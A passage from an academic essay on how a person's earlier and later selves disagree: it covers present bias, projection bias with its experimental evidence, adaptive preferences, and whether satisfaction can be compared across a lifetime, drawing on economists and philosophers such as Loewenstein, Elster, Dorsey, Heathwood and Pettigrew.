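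On average, participants chose about 14% more work when it was for a later day. The researchers' estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and from 0.93 to 1.09 for money. A β of 1 means no bias, and the estimates for money were not reliably different from 1.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had found a similar difference in 2015, with β estimates of 0.89 for effort and 0.99 for money. Augenblick and Rabin in 2019 and Fedyk in 2024 assumed the bias was the same for both and put β between 0.81 and 0.86. The average person in these experiments is therefore close to the point where the selves in the example start to disagree.

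People also differ a great deal. In the 2026 experiment, participants' median estimated β for effort was 0.91. Someone with that bias would do the task today, since 0.91 × 12 is more than 10. About a third of participants had no present bias over effort, or had the opposite bias. The main analysis covered only 80 people and excluded those whose choices were least consistent. The experiment concerned a few minutes of typing, so it is weak evidence about how people treat their careers or pensions.

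More precise estimates of β would show how much a person's selves disagree, but not which self is right, because Bernheim's competing explanations all fit the same value.

### Whether a theory of identity can say which self has authority

We might be able to decide which self to follow if we knew what makes someone the same person over time. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) explore this possibility in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, after rejecting several simpler rules as arbitrary, such as always following the present self or always following the first one. Another simple rule is to let the majority decide, which in the example would mean doing the task today, by two votes to one. But it gives each self an equal vote without justification, and the result could change if we counted a self for every hour instead of every day.

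Mitrouchev and Buonomo also criticise rules that give one self supreme authority, and they count Bernheim and Rangel's criterion among these. That classification seems wrong, at least for the criterion's basic version, which keeps the conflicting choices and leaves the options unranked.

They argue that economists should first establish what makes someone persist as one individual, and they find problems with each of four theories:

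| What makes someone the same person | A difficulty |
|---|---|
| **Psychological links**, such as memories, intentions and preferences | The preferences that are supposed to link the selves are the ones that conflict |
| **Physical continuity** of the living body | If surgeons moved your cerebrum into another body, you would seem to go with it |
| **A life story** in which the person makes sense of what they have done | There must already be one person who lasts long enough to tell the story |
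| **Social relations**, such as a place in a family or community | Economists would have to ask whether people should conform to social norms |

Mitrouchev and Buonomo find the social theory interesting, but conclude that philosophers have not reached a consensus on any of the four theories. They still think a correct theory would help, and give the example of John, who first prefers an academic career to travelling round the world and then changes his mind. If psychological links make him one person, economists might have grounds for following his rational preferences and treating his decision to quit as a mistake. If his life story makes him one person, the career may be better for him at first and travelling better later. If social relations make him one person, travelling may be better for him throughout, provided that his personal values should prevail over the pressures around him.

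In the first and third cases, the verdict depends on a further assumption about which preferences are rational or which values should prevail. In the second, the verdict is only that each option is better at a different time, which leaves the conflict unresolved. Mitrouchev and Buonomo claim only that a theory of identity is relevant to, and perhaps necessary for, determining which option is best for John.

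The procrastination example suggests that a theory of identity would not be enough. On any of the four theories, someone who puts off an unpleasant task until tomorrow will normally still be the same person tomorrow, but today's self and tomorrow's self still disagree about the delay.

Identity might matter more in Nagel's case, where the selves are decades apart. If the psychological links between them have weakened, each may have reason to give the other less weight, as Pettigrew suggests. But this distance is the same in both directions, so it gives neither self more authority than the other.

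## Whether people can predict their own future preferences

A twenty-five-year-old who wants to give their seventy-year-old self a say in a choice has to know what that self will want. Pettigrew's average needs a number from each future self, and diagonalism can guide a choice only if people know how they will feel about a life once they are leading it. Paul and Gelman disagreed about whether people can know this before a life-changing experience. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people predict their own tastes, mostly in smaller matters such as snacks, coffee mugs and time spent on a phone.

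In many of these tests people knew which way their tastes would change but underestimated how far. In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this tendency into a formula. They write u(c, s) for the utility someone gets from consuming c in state s, where the state is whatever shapes their tastes, such as hunger, mood or habit. A person who is now in state s′ predicts their utility in state s as:

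predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The prediction is correct if α is 0, while at 1 the person expects to keep their present tastes. Values in between indicate projection bias, which is stronger when α is larger.

In the attitude grid for Nagel's case, the young person values youth at 4 and old age at 1, and in old age will value youth at 1 and old age at 2. If α is 0.4, the formula implies that the young person expects to value old age, when it comes, at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and to look back on youth at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. They therefore expect to go on ranking youth higher, and don't foresee any conflict with their older self. The grid's numbers are arbitrary, but with these numbers the person who has to choose will fail to foresee the conflict whenever α is above 0.25.

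Loewenstein and colleagues admit that the formula is too simple to be a general definition, because it uses the same α for every kind of change. This implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would be equally bad at predicting their preferences in either condition. The formula also adds utilities from two different states, which is valid only if both are on the same scale.

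### Hunger, ownership and fatigue

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and less healthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. They also knew at which of these times the snack would arrive. The percentages who chose an unhealthy snack were:

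| | Will be hungry | Will have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry now** | 78% | 42% |
| **Just eaten now** | 56% | 26% |

Suppose the 78% and the 26% show people's real tastes when hungry and when full, since those two groups chose for a time when they would be in the same state. The figure for hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should then also have been 26%. It was 42%, which is 16 of the 52 points towards their present tastes, so α is about 0.31. (Another count in the paper implies 44%, which would make α about 0.35.) For people who had just eaten and were choosing for a time when they would be hungry, the figure was 56%, which is 22 points short of 78%, so α is about 0.42. These estimates are rough, because the formula concerns how much a person values a snack and not how many people choose it. Inexperience can't explain the errors, since everyone has often been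 hungry.

Some people probably chose fruit for the following week because they wanted their later selves to eat it, not because they predicted they would want it. When the researchers came back and let everyone choose again, about 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias and not to a failure of prediction, because people switched even when they were equally hungry on both occasions. But a wish to control one's later self doesn't explain why hungry people ordered more chocolate for a time when they would have just had lunch, since hardly anyone thinks they ought to eat chocolate on a full stomach.

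Ownership has a similar effect. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who owned a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each guess was in the right direction but covered only a little over half the gap between the two prices. In a related experiment, people who bid for an object and got feedback learned over five rounds to raise their bids, but started too low again when a new object replaced the first.

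*Failures in Forecasting* compares people's predictions about others with their predictions about themselves in an experiment on fatigue. Workers said how much more of a tedious task they were willing to do, some while fairly fresh and others after doing a lot of it. Other participants, who also did the task, then guessed the workers' answers. On average, they guessed correctly when they were as tired as the workers they were judging. Fresh participants substantially overestimated how much tired workers would do, and tired participants underestimated how much fresh workers would do. The accurate guesses suggest that the participants understood the task well enough and went wrong only about a state they were not in. The workers also mispredicted their own future willingness to work.

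People sometimes make the opposite mistake and expect their tastes to change more than they do. Read and van Leeuwen mention earlier experiments in which people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same food or music, and asked for more variety in their snacks than they turned out to want. Noise may be another exception, since people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge the noise exception, but say that virtually all the other evidence they know of fits their model. That seems too strong given the results on food and music.

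### Overspending and impulse purchases

Loewenstein and colleagues use the model to explain why people might spend too much early in life. They assume that enjoyment comes from spending more than one is used to, and that spending more now raises the amount one will be used to later.

Suppose someone has 120 units of money to spend over two periods. Their satisfaction in each period is the square root of the amount by which their spending exceeds their habit. Their habit is zero in the first period and equals their first-period spending in the second. The best plan is to spend 20 and then 100, which gives √20 + √80, or about 13.4. If α is 1, they spend 60 in each period and get only √60, or about 7.7, because the second 60 equals their habit and adds no satisfaction. With a moderate bias, such as an α of 0.4, they spend about 27.5 in the first period, which is over a third too much but lowers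 their total satisfaction by less than 1%.

The bias can also make people abandon their plans. As someone gets used to a higher standard of living, extra money matters more to them. Using a three-period model, Loewenstein and colleagues show that, on plausible assumptions, the person spends more in the second period than planned. They suggest people may also put off retirement for this reason, though they note some evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well.

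The addict in Becker and Murphy's theory has an α of 0 and foresees exactly how the habit will grow, but real smokers don't seem to. Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence that, among American high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, only 15% predicted that they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Overconfidence about willpower may explain part of this gap, since heavy smokers also underestimated their chances of continuing, though by less. A study of heroin addicts better isolates the effect of craving. At a clinic that gave them a substitute drug, they chose between an extra dose and extra cash, both for a visit five days later. Those who chose just before receiving their regular dose valued the future extra dose almost twice as highly as those who chose just after.

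With durable goods, a passing mood can lead people to misjudge how much they will value what they buy. For example, a tent costs $120 and will last for 100 days of use. Its owner would value it at an average of $1 a day, or $100 in all, so it is not worth buying. But on a sunny day in the shop, the customer feels that it is worth $2 a day. With an α of 0.4, they expect to value it at 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $2 = $1.40 a day, or $140 in all, so they buy it.

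If the customer had only one chance to buy, gloomy days would cause as many mistakes as sunny ones. With repeated chances, the model predicts too many purchases overall, because a person who wrongly leaves a good tent in the shop can come back for it, but one who wrongly buys a bad tent is usually stuck with it. The model also gives a reason for laws that let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days.

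### Coats, cars, gyms and phones

Catalogue orders provide a good test because customers can return what they buy. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimate that customers are 3.95 percent more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F lower. The effect is small, but if cold weather had simply reminded people that they needed a coat, they would have no obvious reason to return more coats.

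*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* covers far more purchases, over forty million vehicles and four million houses. The weather on the day of purchase strongly affected whether people bought convertibles, four-wheel drives and black cars. A swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to the price of houses that went under contract in summer than in winter. Being able to use the pool a few months sooner should matter little to someone who will own the house for years. But the data don't include the buyers' later opinions. Sunshine might change what weather people expect, or how often they expect to drive with the roof down, rather than how much they expect to enjoy it.

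A study of gym attendance produced a less reliable result. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not exercise regularly at a gym. They offered about half of them $100 to go twice a week for four weeks. Afterwards this group made 0.188 more visits a week than the others, or about one extra visit every five weeks. Acland and Levy interpreted the difference as a new habit, and found that people had apparently not predicted it.

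But März (2019), in *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"*, showed that the reported estimates were wrong and that the correct ones do not confirm any habit, so the participants were right not to predict one. They did overestimate how often they would go, forecasting between two and five and a half times their actual attendance. Acland and Levy attribute this error to people underestimating their own present bias, so it is weak evidence about whether people foresee changes in taste.

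A larger experiment did find that phone use was habit-forming. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recorded the phone use of about 2,000 American adults. They offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. During that time, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a 39% reduction. After the payments ended, the group's use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day lower over the three weeks after that.

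People predicted all this rather well. Before the bonus began, they expected it to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and they expected part of the reduction to last. But they barely acted on these predictions. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks in advance, so anyone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. In the researchers' model, people with no projection bias would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day in advance. The actual reduction was about 2 minutes, and may have been zero, which implies an α of about 0.9.

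There are reasons to be cautious about that figure. During the waiting period, the researchers sent three text messages reminding people that there was no bonus for cutting down early. The messages were accurate, but they may have discouraged some people from starting early. The participants had also volunteered through social media advertisements, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic.

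Even so, an α inferred from behaviour does not necessarily measure a mistaken forecast. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people know about the habit but choose as if they were not paying attention to it. If so, warning people that an app is habit-forming may not help much. A policy brief based on the same experiment (Brookings, 2026) reports that a March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

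### Illness and the changes of a decade

Serious illness is closer than snacks and apps to the choices that divide Nagel's two selves, because it can change what a person cares about for years. Loewenstein and colleagues report a 1978 study in which people rated quality of life on long-term dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Non-patients predicted 0.39, while dialysis patients reported 0.56.

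The difference matters when governments decide which treatments to pay for. On the patients' rating, keeping someone alive on dialysis for a year is worth 0.56 instead of 0.39, but restoring a patient to perfect health adds only 0.44 a year instead of 0.61.

Patients may use the scale differently from other people, as a later section discusses. But when researchers made the scales more precise, the gap grew. It sometimes shrank when they encouraged non-patients to think about how they would adapt, which suggests that non-patients had underestimated their own adaptation. In another study, researchers avoided comparing different groups by asking people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without the operation. Those who got a kidney had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who did not had a higher one.

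These results make it harder to rely on instructions that people write for their own future medical care. In one survey, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of people who had cancer. The healthy people may have failed to imagine how much three months would mean to them. But some may have thought that nobody should endure so much to live a little longer, and would want that view to prevail even if illness changed their mind. A better forecast of their future feelings would probably change the answers of those who had failed to imagine them, but not of those who objected on principle. Preferences may also vary during the illness itself. In a study of 168 cancer patients in hospital at the end of their lives, the will to live fluctuated by an average of 30% within twelve hours.

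In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some people reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than slightly younger people expected. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think they have only just become who they will always be. In one study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

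The comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the psychologists could check this against a survey that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart. The real changes were larger than the ones people predicted.

A more basic objection is that a forecast of little change may be sensible. Suppose someone's attachment to tradition is certain to move by two points in the next decade, but is as likely to rise as to fall. Their best single guess is that it will stay where it is, even though they know it will change. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, since anyone who knows that favourites fade should pay less for a distant concert, whichever band they come to prefer. But people may also pay less to see a band they loved ten years ago because the band has got worse.

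There is good evidence that people underestimate how much hunger, fatigue and owning something will change what they want, and fairly good evidence that they underestimate how well they will adapt to illness. The evidence that they fail to foresee changes in their basic values is weaker, although those changes matter most for choosing a career or deciding whether to have a child.

### Mistaken forecasts and extra weight on the present

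Projection bias can reverse the result of a theory that gives weight to later selves' values. In the parenthood example used earlier for Pettigrew's average, the present self values a childless life at 10 and parenthood at 4, while a childless future self would value their life at 8 and a future parent would value theirs at 12. If the present self has a weight of 0.3, parenthood scores 9.6 and the childless life 8.6. If the person's α is 0.4, they expect to value parenthood at 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8, and the childless life at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8. With these forecasts, parenthood scores about 7.4 and the childless life about 9.2, so they stay childless, although parenthood is the better choice by their own weights.

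Someone who predicted their later tastes correctly but gave their present self a weight of 0.58 would get the same scores. A weight of w on the present self combined with a bias of α leads to the same choices as accurate forecasts and a weight of w + α(1 − w). Choices alone therefore can't show whether a person has misjudged their later tastes or simply cares less about them. This is a problem for Pettigrew's test for nudges, because he suggests that officials could learn people's weights partly from their past choices. Officials would then mistake some of the bias for a considered preference for the present.

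Loewenstein and colleagues treat the bias as an error because they measure success by what they call true utility, the sum of how satisfying each moment is, judged by the person's tastes at that moment. This is close to comparing numbers on the diagonal of an attitude grid. They hope the model will help economists judge, for example, whether people are right to become addicts. They add that the bias might sometimes offset other mistakes, as when an exaggerated fear of paralysis makes a reckless person more careful. But they assume, without argument, that true utility is the right standard. Under Parfit's present-aim theory, a person who chooses entirely by present tastes may be making no mistake, even if those tastes will not last.

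To tell whether someone has made a mistake by their own lights, we need to know what they expected as well as what they chose. The phone users predicted correctly, so their high α might mean they did not much care how hard the paid weeks would be. Their other choices make inattention more likely. When the researchers let some of them set limits on their own screen time, 78% set limits that restricted their use, and on average they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

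Bad forecasts can also be a problem for people who, like MacIntosh, think later preferences matter only to the extent that we now want to satisfy them. If someone with this view wants to please their older self but guesses wrongly what that self will want, they fail to satisfy their present preference as well as their later ones.

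## Whether it matters how a preference came about

Someone could predict exactly what they will want at seventy and still doubt that getting it would be good for them. Someone about to take Bricker's complacency pill, for example, can predict that they will be content. If diagonalism is right, it seems we can improve lives just as well by changing people as by changing their circumstances. Some philosophers reply that certain preferences should count for less, or not at all, because of how they came about.

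### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), Elster calls preferences adaptive when people adjust their wants to what they think they can get. Von Weizsäcker uses the term in a different sense. The standard example of Elster's sense is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, the fox loses nothing when somebody fences off the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never have them, so Elster finds it hard to justify the fence by appealing to the fox's preferences.

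The fable of the fox and the grapes can describe two different foxes. One falsely believes that the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. The other stops liking grapes without making any mistake. The second fox is the harder case for a preference theory that already corrects for false beliefs.

Elster does not object when people see that an ambition is hopeless and deliberately cultivate others, which he calls character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts in Elster of how this differs from adaptation, and rejects them all. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but Colburn replies that deliberate changes have causes too. Elster also says that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but so does getting hungry. Finally, he says that character planning is guided by preferences about preferences. Colburn answers with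 Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who doesn't want to wash the dishes, but whose upbringing has made her want to be rid of such disobedient wishes. Suppressing them would hardly make her more autonomous.

Colburn's own test is whether the real explanation of a preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream in the interval. Once viewers learn this, they must either find some other reason to want it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the fox can't sincerely think, "The grapes are sour because they are out of reach." The test works well for the fox who deceives himself. But the fox who went off grapes could truthfully say, "I lost interest when I saw I'd never get any."

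### Contentment with deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen found the same problem in measures of poverty. People who have been poor for a long time may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so a measure based on satisfied desires will overstate how well off they are. Sen observes in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) that a rural Indian woman asked about her own welfare may answer by describing her family's. Elsewhere he cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers rated their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, though they were unlikely to have been so much healthier.

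The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to expect better. If wellbeing is measured by satisfied desires, the programme at first made them worse off, because it gave them a new desire without improving their water. Nussbaum instead judges their situation by a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as living in good health. A preference theorist can explain part of this case without such a list. The women presumably never wanted their children to fall ill, so anyone who taught them what dirty water does was giving them information relevant to a preference they already had.

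*Disability, rationality, and justice* identifies an ambiguity in these arguments. Calling a preference adaptive may mean that it is a poor guide to how well off someone is, or that it is a poor guide to what others owe them. The villagers could have a right to clean water even if they were living happily without it. Elster's conclusion about the fence is also about justice, and it doesn't show that the fox who stopped wanting grapes is any worse off.

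### Defences of adaptation

Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences, meaning those that respond to limited options, are fully rational and worth acting on. People's preferences normally respond to their past choices and circumstances, and Bruckner sees no general reason to distrust the adaptive ones. He would exclude only those that the person would not endorse on reflection.

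An example from Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, supports the view that a preference can count even if someone formed it because she couldn't have what she first wanted. Ann, a teenager with a terrible voice, longs to be a pop star, and Zinke thinks her parents should interest her in something else, such as painting. If Ann came to love painting, it would be strange to tell her that this love didn't count because she took up painting when she couldn't sing.

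Bruckner admits that he has not settled what sort of reflection is needed. People can sincerely endorse irrational preferences, but if they had to know everything about the alternatives, hardly any preference would pass.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* makes the narrower criticism that some people unknowingly change what they mean by the reasons they give. For example, a man might want an interesting job, by which he means one with difficult problems. He then settles for a routine job and calls it interesting because of his colleagues. He has reasoned badly, but he may still enjoy the job.

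Elizabeth Barnes objects to explaining away disabled people's contentment as adaptation. She defends the view that disability makes someone different but does not by itself make them worse off. She argues that if we could dismiss people's contentment merely because others thought their condition unfortunate, we would also have to dismiss what gay people say about their lives in a hostile society. Barnes (2016), replying to Kahane and Savulescu, adds that judging the testimony of a marginalised group raises special problems. *Disability, rationality, and justice* agrees that widespread mistrust of such groups can itself be an injustice, but warns that believing every report of contentment could hide real deprivation.

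These are good reasons to listen to disabled people, but they don't show that any particular report is accurate. Many disabled people are happy with their bodies but complain about pain, inaccessible buildings and other people's attitudes. This is stronger evidence that their reports are accurate, because people who simply adapted to whatever they had would approve of all of it. The dialysis patients in the previous section also rated their lives well below life in perfect health. The widows near Calcutta hardly complained even about their health, so their contentment is much weaker evidence that their lives were going well.

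Even selective contentment leaves one question open. Someone may value being disabled, and not want to change, while finding that it makes life harder.

### Dorsey on wanting what you have

Most critics of engineered contentment look for a fault in the new preference, but Dorsey (*Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, 2018) thinks there need not be one. In his example, Faith is a pilot who can either become an astronaut or take a pill that makes her want to stay a pilot. If preferences determine what is good for her, the two choices seem equally prudent. Dorsey argues that this follows only if we accept two further premises, both of which we can reject.

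On one view, what is good for you is the combination of wanting something and having it, so you can produce the good by changing either what you want or what you have. Dorsey thinks that the good is the thing you want, and that your wanting it makes it good for you. If Faith wants to be an astronaut, for example, the good for her is being an astronaut.

The other premise is that your reasons depend on how well off each option would leave you overall. Dorsey instead ties them to particular goods, so that you have reason to bring about whatever is good for you. The pill makes being a pilot good for Faith when it wasn't before, but it doesn't bring about anything that is good for her. One might reply that being a pilot will be good for her once she has taken the pill. Dorsey answers that a fact can't favour an action if it would become a reason only because you performed that action.

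Bykvist accepts the premise about combinations, so Dorsey's argument applies to his view. But Dorsey agrees that Faith would be equally well off either way. His argument therefore shows only that a prudent person need not always choose the option diagonalism ranks highest, not that diagonalism measures wellbeing incorrectly.

In *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change Your Desires …*, Heathwood (2024) replies with a version of the case in which Faith would change her mind simply by thinking longer. The structure is the same, so Dorsey seems committed to saying that she would be imprudent to keep thinking. Heathwood suspects that people side with Dorsey because they dislike mind-altering pills, respect long-held ambitions and think being an astronaut is a greater achievement.

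Another case involves none of the three influences. Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white, but would prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will be glad of whichever colour he picks. It doesn't seem to matter which he chooses, yet Dorsey's view implies that he should choose white now.

In Heathwood's last case, Steven has severe depression and doesn't care what the weather is like. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. He should obviously take the drug that will make him like the cold, even though he has no present preference that this choice would satisfy.

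Dorsey may have an answer to this case. In a footnote, he considers allowing overall wellbeing to provide weak reasons, which would favour the right drug for Steven. But this doesn't help with Riesen, who would be equally well off with either colour, so his present preference would still favour white.

Heathwood concludes that changing your desires to fit the world is just as good for you as changing the world to fit your desires. This is plausible for paint, since few people care how they came to prefer a colour, but people do care how they lose an ambition, as Yu pointed out in defending the desire theory. Yu gives Faith's ambition to become an astronaut a strength of 5 and her wish to keep that ambition a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut is then worth 5 + 3 = 8, and taking the pill is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If the pill also gave her an equally strong wish to be rid of the ambition, taking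 it would be worth 5. If the new wish were twice as strong, taking the pill would be worth 8, and Yu accepts that the two options would then be equally prudent. A preference theory can therefore give weight to a preference's history when the person cares about it, but a drug that creates a strong enough opposing wish can cancel that weight.

### Four filters and three histories

A theorist who wants to exclude some preferences because of their origin needs a general test. Suppose a woman of thirty wants to be a concert pianist and has no interest in repairing pianos. At forty she loves repairing them and doesn't miss the stage. This could have happened in three ways:

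- **Education:** She took a course on how pianos work to improve her playing, and discovered how much there was to the craft.
- **Hardship:** She ran out of money, took the only job she could find, in a repair shop, and gradually lost her ambition without realising why.
- **Drug:** She knowingly took a pill that replaced one desire with the other.

The proposed filters give these results:

| | Education | Hardship | Drug |
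|---|---|---|---|
| **She agreed beforehand to the change** | No | No | Yes |
| **Nobody manipulated her** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **She could get her old preference back** | Probably not | Perhaps, with more money | Only with an antidote |
| **She approves on reflection** | Yes | Probably | Yes |

If a new preference counts only when the person consented to that change, then oddly, the preference Ann got from the pill counts and the one she got from the course doesn't. She agreed to what the pill would do but never agreed to let the course end her ambition. This rule would also exclude most of the preferences people get from their upbringing, including Ann's love of painting. We could instead require only that she agreed to the process, knowing that it might change her, but then both preferences would count.

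The rule against manipulation doesn't exclude a preference caused by hardship, since nobody meant to change her. Colburn's test might exclude it, if she could keep the preference only by not seeing where it came from, but the test would still allow a change caused by a pill she took knowingly. If her employer had secretly put the same pill in her coffee, the change would fail both the consent and the manipulation tests, yet she would enjoy the workshop just as much. The employer would clearly have wronged her, but it doesn't follow that her later years would go worse than if she had taken the pill herself.

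Being able to reverse a change in preferences is a useful precaution beforehand, in case the forecast is wrong. It is a poor test of the change afterwards, because nobody can unlearn what a good course taught them, and someone who could take an antidote to their contentment may never want to.

She ends up with the same attitudes in all three histories, so approval on reflection can't distinguish between them unless learning how her preference arose changes her mind. It might in the hardship case, if she realised that she had given up the stage only for lack of money. But preferences about preferences can change too, as Pettigrew pointed out, so a more thorough pill could ensure her approval.

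None of these filters accepts the education while rejecting both the hardship and the drug, although many people would probably want that result. The natural reason for wanting it is that only the course taught her something about pianos. But what she learnt may have appealed to a love of skill or sound that she already had, in which case the course informed her deeper preferences without changing them. If it didn't appeal to anything she already cared about, then saying that she learnt to appreciate the craft assumes that it was worth loving before she loved it.

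### Which filters need a further standard

That assumption relies on a standard of value other than her preferences. Zinke finds a similar problem with satisfying people's existing preferences before creating new ones. This priority seems to rest on respect for the person's autonomy or identity, which has no natural place in a theory where only satisfied preferences matter. The filters based on consent and manipulation have the same problem, unless the person cares about these things, as Yu supposes Faith does. Reversibility needs no further standard if it is only a precaution. Reflection needs none if the person's own way of reflecting is good enough, but it needs one if a theorist has to specify what counts as reflecting well.

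Satisfying a preference can also fail to benefit a person even when the preference meets every condition on how it came about. Parfit imagines a drug that makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy. Suppose you agreed to take it, knew how it worked, could stop at any time and approved of the arrangement. If the doses gave you no pleasure, it is hard to believe they would improve your life. In Steven's case, by contrast, a drug gives him a new preference and he is better off for having it.

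A filter could still be useful as a rough guide to who would benefit from a change. To test one, researchers could compare people who have the same preferences now but acquired them in different ways. For example, they could offer free performance training to piano repairers who had once wanted to perform. If most of those who gave up because of hardship accepted and were glad they did, while most of those who changed through education declined, then how their preferences had changed would predict whether they would benefit from the offer. We would learn less if both groups declined, since people may refuse a change simply because they are used to what they have.

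Researchers would also need a measure of benefit that doesn't rely on the preferences in question. They could use pain, illness or daily mood, which people usually care about before and after their preferences change. A medical examination of the widows near Calcutta could have shown whether their answers misrepresented their health. But if two repairers did equally well on every such measure, evidence of this kind could not show that one was worse off because hardship had changed her.

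## Whether satisfaction can be compared between an earlier and a later self

Two people who both rate their lives at 7 out of 10 are equally satisfied only if a 7 means the same to each of them, and one may rate more strictly than the other. A person's own standards may also change between the ages of twenty-five and seventy, which matters much more to some theories of wellbeing than to others.

### What each view has to compare

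The intrapersonal Pareto criterion and Bykvist's Dominance principle use only the order in which each self ranks the options, and the present-aim theory uses only one self's preferences. None of them compares how strongly different selves feel, so none requires a common scale. Averages and comparisons along the diagonal do require one.

A scale has a unit and a zero, and either can cause trouble. In the grid for Nagel's case, the young self values youth at 4 and old age at 1, and the older self values them at 1 and 2. Suppose we multiply both of the older self's numbers by 4, which changes the unit, or add 3 to both, which moves the zero. The older self prefers old age in every version, but the verdicts change:

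| Older self's values for youth and old age | Average of the two selves | Comparison on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Youth, 2.5 to 1.5 | Youth, 4 to 2 |
| 4 and 8 (multiplied by 4) | Old age, 4.5 to 4 | Old age, 8 to 4 |
| 4 and 5 (raised by 3) | Youth, 4 to 3 | Old age, 5 to 4 |

Moving the zero on the older self's scale doesn't change which period has the higher average, because it shifts both averages equally. It can reverse the diagonal comparison, which uses only one of the older self's two numbers.

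Pettigrew shows that an average also needs a common zero when the options contain different selves. In the parenthood example, with equal weights, the childless life averages 9 and parenthood averages 8. Adding 3 to the future parent's numbers raises their value for parenthood from 12 to 15, which raises parenthood's average to 9.5. Parenthood then ranks higher, because the childless life doesn't contain that self and its average stays at 9.

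In Bykvist's grids, zero stands for neutrality. Adding 3 would turn a neutral attitude into a favourable one. So if each self can tell whether they like their life, diagonalism already has a zero point and lacks only a common unit.

### The sceptical view

Many economists have doubted that anyone could find a common scale for satisfaction. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction, so economists have no scientific way to test whether one person gains more than another loses.

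We can't compare a person's satisfaction at two ages just by looking at their choices. Economists can measure how strongly someone wants a thing by the risks they would take to get it. If you are indifferent between a job and a gamble with a 70% chance of your best outcome and a 30% chance of your worst, the job lies 70% of the way from worst to best. But this doesn't measure how big the gap between your worst and best outcomes is compared with someone else's, or with your own at another age.

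Pettigrew replies that strength of desire is a real feature of people's minds that also affects how much they hope for something and how disappointed they are without it. He quotes Harsanyi's example of a man who risked his life escaping a despotic government to get a university education. The man presumably wanted the education badly, but he might instead have cared less than most people about staying alive. How disappointed he would be if a university turned him away would help us tell which.

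Robbins's doubt is also weaker within one life. A seventy-year-old remembers being twenty-five, while nobody remembers being somebody else.

### Arrow's theorem applied to one person

If we could not compare how strongly the selves prefer things at all, we could combine only their rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' rankings into one, and Pettigrew applies Arrow's conditions to a person's selves. If every self prefers one option to another, the combined ranking should too. No single self should always determine the result. The order of two options should depend only on how the selves rank those two, not on where they place a third. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can meet these conditions and produce a consistent ranking whatever the selves prefer.

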